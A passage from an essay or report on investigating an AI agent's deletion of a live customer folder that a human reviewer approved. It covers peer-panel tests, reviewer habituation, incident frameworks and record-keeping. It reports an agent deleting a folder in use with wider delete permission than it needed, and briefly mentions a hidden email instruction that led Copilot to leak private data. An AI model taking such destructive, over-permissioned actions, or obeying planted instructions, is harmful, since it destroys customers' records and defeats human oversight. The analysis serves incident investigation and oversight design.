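The live records were available in Dekker's sense, but she had to open another page to see them. The size and the tag were clearly visible, but they looked much like those of other requests she had approved without trouble.

The last step is to ask why approving made sense to her. Opening and reading a folder's history takes about 40 seconds, so doing it for every request would have added nearly four and a half hours to her day. But doing it only for the 24 tagged requests would have added 16 minutes, so lack of time is not a full explanation. A better one is that she probably saw the tag as routine. The logs show that in the month before the deletion she had opened the history for about one tagged request in ten, and so had her colleagues.

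### Thirty peers

The investigators still don't know whether a competent reviewer would have stopped the request, but they can find out by showing it to competent reviewers who don't know what happened.

Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, tried this with a CT scan from a settled lawsuit in which four expert witnesses had identified three abnormalities that the original radiologist did not report. They mixed it with five other scans and gave all six to 31 radiologists who knew nothing of the lawsuit. The case rested on a 1-millimetre widening of joints in the spine, and none of the 31 reported it. Nineteen reported a fractured vertebra, one of the other two abnormalities. According to AuntMinnie's *AJR study finds holes in malpractice expert witness testimony*, the 31 radiologists believed that the study was evaluating their own performance,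 so they were probably being careful. The expert witnesses knew about the injury, but they were also paid by one side, so the study cannot show how much of the gap was due to hindsight.

For Priya's case, 30 reviewers who have not heard about the deletion each work through 200 real requests on the same screen and at the usual pace, which takes two and a half hours. The investigators change the customers' names, put the disputed request near the end, and decide beforehand that rejecting or escalating it counts as stopping it. Nine of the 30 reviewers stop it, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%.

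The investigators also count how many harmless deletions the peers stop, because someone who rejects everything would stop tmp-0417 too. If the peers stop 10% of the harmless ones, about three of the nine might have stopped it without noticing anything unusual.

The result does not support a finding that Priya missed what a competent reviewer would have caught. Suppose, as with the stopped car, that a fifth of reviewers are inattentive at any moment. If inattentive reviewers approve everything and attentive ones approve this request 70% of the time, as the peers did, her approval raises the probability that she was inattentive from 20% to only 26%.

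The company's 50 reviewers handle 20,000 requests a day. If one in 20,000 is like tmp-0417, they will see 250 of these in a year of 250 working days. If they stop 30% of them, as in the test, they will let about 175 through, or roughly 130 to 208 given the test's interval. Priya would see about five a year, so replacing her with someone who never made a mistake would prevent three or four of the 175.

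The investigators can check the prediction of 175 such deletions a year by searching the logs for other approved deletions of folders that a live account was using. If they find only four, such requests are probably much rarer than one in 20,000, and the company's risk is smaller. That would not change the verdict on Priya, which depends on how many peers stopped the request.

The obvious remedy is software that refuses to delete any folder a live account uses. Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence for preferring this to a better screen. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers with a plain prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those with a full log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those whose screen stated the combined effect of those steps approved 24.2%. Chance could explain the difference between the last two figures.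 In a separate test without volunteers, software that blocked suspicious actions cut one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### If 28 of the 30 had stopped it

Suppose instead that 28 of the 30 peers had stopped the request. The detection rate would be 93%, with an interval of about 79% to 98%. Under the same assumptions, the probability that Priya was inattentive would rise from 20% to 79%.

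Even then, two peers missed it. At that rate about 17 such requests a year would get through, or one per reviewer every three years, so a single miss is consistent with ordinary care. If Priya's log showed 41 seconds on this request and a normal pace all day, the fair finding would be that she once missed something most of her colleagues would have caught.

The finding would be different if the log showed that she had approved this request and the 60 before it in two seconds each, while colleagues with the same queue took 45 seconds. Nobody can read and consider the description, size and tag that quickly 61 times in a row. Approving requests that way would have been a lapse even if every folder had been empty, just as Vasquez's 26.5-second look at the console in Tempe was a lapse even though nothing happened on that loop. The investigators would still have to find out why she was rushing,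 for example whether she was ill or her manager had set a speed target.

### Where the test can go wrong

Like the radiologists on a blinded panel, the peers know they are being tested and may expect a trap. They also see dangerous requests more often than Priya did, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this effect, and it is hard to reduce. The peers saw one dangerous request in 200, while Priya's ordinary work contained one in 20,000, so a catch rate of 30% is probably too high for her work, as 93% would be.

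It is hard to say by how much. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, included no condition in which targets were rarer than 1%. It also describes studies in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and approval reviewers seldom get that feedback. The company can at least measure how much the test changed its reviewers' behavior. On the job, they opened the history for one tagged request in ten. If they opened it for four in ten during the test, they were much more careful than usual.

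The company could also get round the problem by inserting fake dangerous requests into the ordinary queue and setting the software to ignore any approval of them. One per reviewer per month would give the company 600 results a year without anyone having to sit a test.

Peers may also share bad habits, which was the weakness of the New Zealand authority's substitution test. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. But if reviewers do become less careful together, a panel of them will approve code that a new reviewer would question.

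Comparing Priya with her peers can therefore show that she was no worse than they were, but not that they were good enough. A panel of newly trained reviewers would help, though even careful people disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52.

A calculation like the one for the Royal Majesty gives a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's habits. If all 50 reviewers opened the history for every tagged request, it would take them about 3,300 hours a year. If that stopped all 175 deletions that now get through, preventing each one would take about 19 hours of checking, which is small compared with the loss of six years of a practice's records. So the shared habit was poor, and the company should have changed it, but it would be unfair to punish one reviewer for doing what all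 of them did.

Small teams can't run the full test, which takes 75 hours of reviewers' time and needs 30 people who have not heard about the failure. Leonard Berlin, a radiologist interviewed by AuntMinnie, called using such panels in court "impractical and naive". Cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, since about a third of Semelka's readers said $100 would be adequate pay for reading scans in a legal case. Several companies could also share a panel. Even a very small panel is useful when nobody on it notices the problem, because if five out of five peers approve the request, the true detection rate is probably below 45%. A team of three can also compare its own logs for free, as the investigators did when they counted how often reviewers opened a folder's history.

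### How published frameworks would handle the case

Most analysis of AI incidents starts from the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on human factors methods such as HFACS and sorts causes into three groups. System factors include the agent's training and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to users and tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act properly.

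This would work well for the agent's part in the deletion. The agent failed to understand that the folder was in use, it had permission to delete more than it needed to, and the scaffolding gave the reviewer a screen that left out the folder's contents. But the detailed list of factors has no category for a person who approves the agent's actions, so an analyst would have no obvious place to record that Priya had 400 requests a day. The omission is understandable, since the incident that Ezell and colleagues analyse involved no approval. In that incident, a flaw let a hidden instruction in an email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot.

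*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, tells insurers to ask whether human oversight was in place and functioning. The company could truthfully answer that a reviewer had approved the deletion. It would be more informative to answer, based on the peer test, that the oversight stopped about 30% of such requests.

Reporting forms can also push investigators towards a conclusion too early. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several of these forms. The OECD's lists overreliance and human error among its causes from the start, while the European Commission's asks only for a likely cause at first and leaves the definitive one to a final report. The Commission's approach is safer because the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, and few companies could rebuild a screen and test 30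 peers in that time. Anyone filling in the OECD's form in the first week would probably tick "human error" for Priya.

Patient-safety practice in England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closest to the review described here. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* separates learning from blame so strictly that it bars learning reviews from determining whether the harm was preventable. Under those rules, investigators could probably use the peer test to assess the screen but not Priya. Questions about her conduct would go to a separate process, and NHS England's *Being fair tool* sets out the tests for that process.

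The series opens with a substitution test much like the New Zealand authority's. If peers would have acted the same way, the case goes back to the learning review unless someone still suspects recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Because 21 of 30 peers approved the request, Priya's case would go back at this point. NHS England does not say how to find out what peers would have done.

If 28 peers had stopped the request, the tool's next questions would be about her training and supervision, and then about whether there was an accepted procedure that staff could realistically follow. "Check deletions carefully" would probably not count as one, but "open the history of every tagged deletion" would, at 16 minutes a day. The procedure question partly addresses shared bad habits, because it covers the rule as well as what colleagues do. The NHS expects smaller providers to do less analysis,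 but a national safety body found that hospitals need more resources to apply the framework consistently, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident*.

### Records to keep beforehand

None of this is possible if the company has kept only the agent's logs. The investigators used six kinds of record.

| Record | What it was for |
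|---|---|
| The approval screen exactly as the reviewer saw it | Showing what was in view and what was a click away |
| Queue order, time per decision and pages opened | Telling 41 seconds from two seconds, and Priya from her colleagues |
| All alerts, including harmless ones | Showing how often the amber tag meant nothing |
| A random sample of ordinary requests | Comparing the disputed request with others, and supplying the peer test |
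| Instructions, targets, staffing and training | Judging whether there was a workable procedure |
| The agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and software versions | Tracing the folder back to that morning's repair |

Ezell and colleagues cover the agent's records in detail, and Sidhu and colleagues add approval pathways and oversight structures. Neither group asks companies to keep a record of what the reviewer's screen showed or a sample of harmless approvals. A 1% sample would be 200 requests a day, enough for one peer's session.

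Companies also need to keep the records for long enough. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. If the veterinary practice had not needed its old records until six weeks after the deletion, a company with that policy would have had no agent logs left to freeze. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default storage period, extend it when an investigation begins, and store logs for longer where agents do riskier work. Riskier work should include deleting customers' files.

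Storing the logs for longer puts privacy at risk, because they contain customers' data and a detailed record of how each reviewer works. A manager could also use the logged timings to set the speed targets that make reviewers careless. The company should therefore agree with its reviewers in advance who may see the timings and for what purpose.
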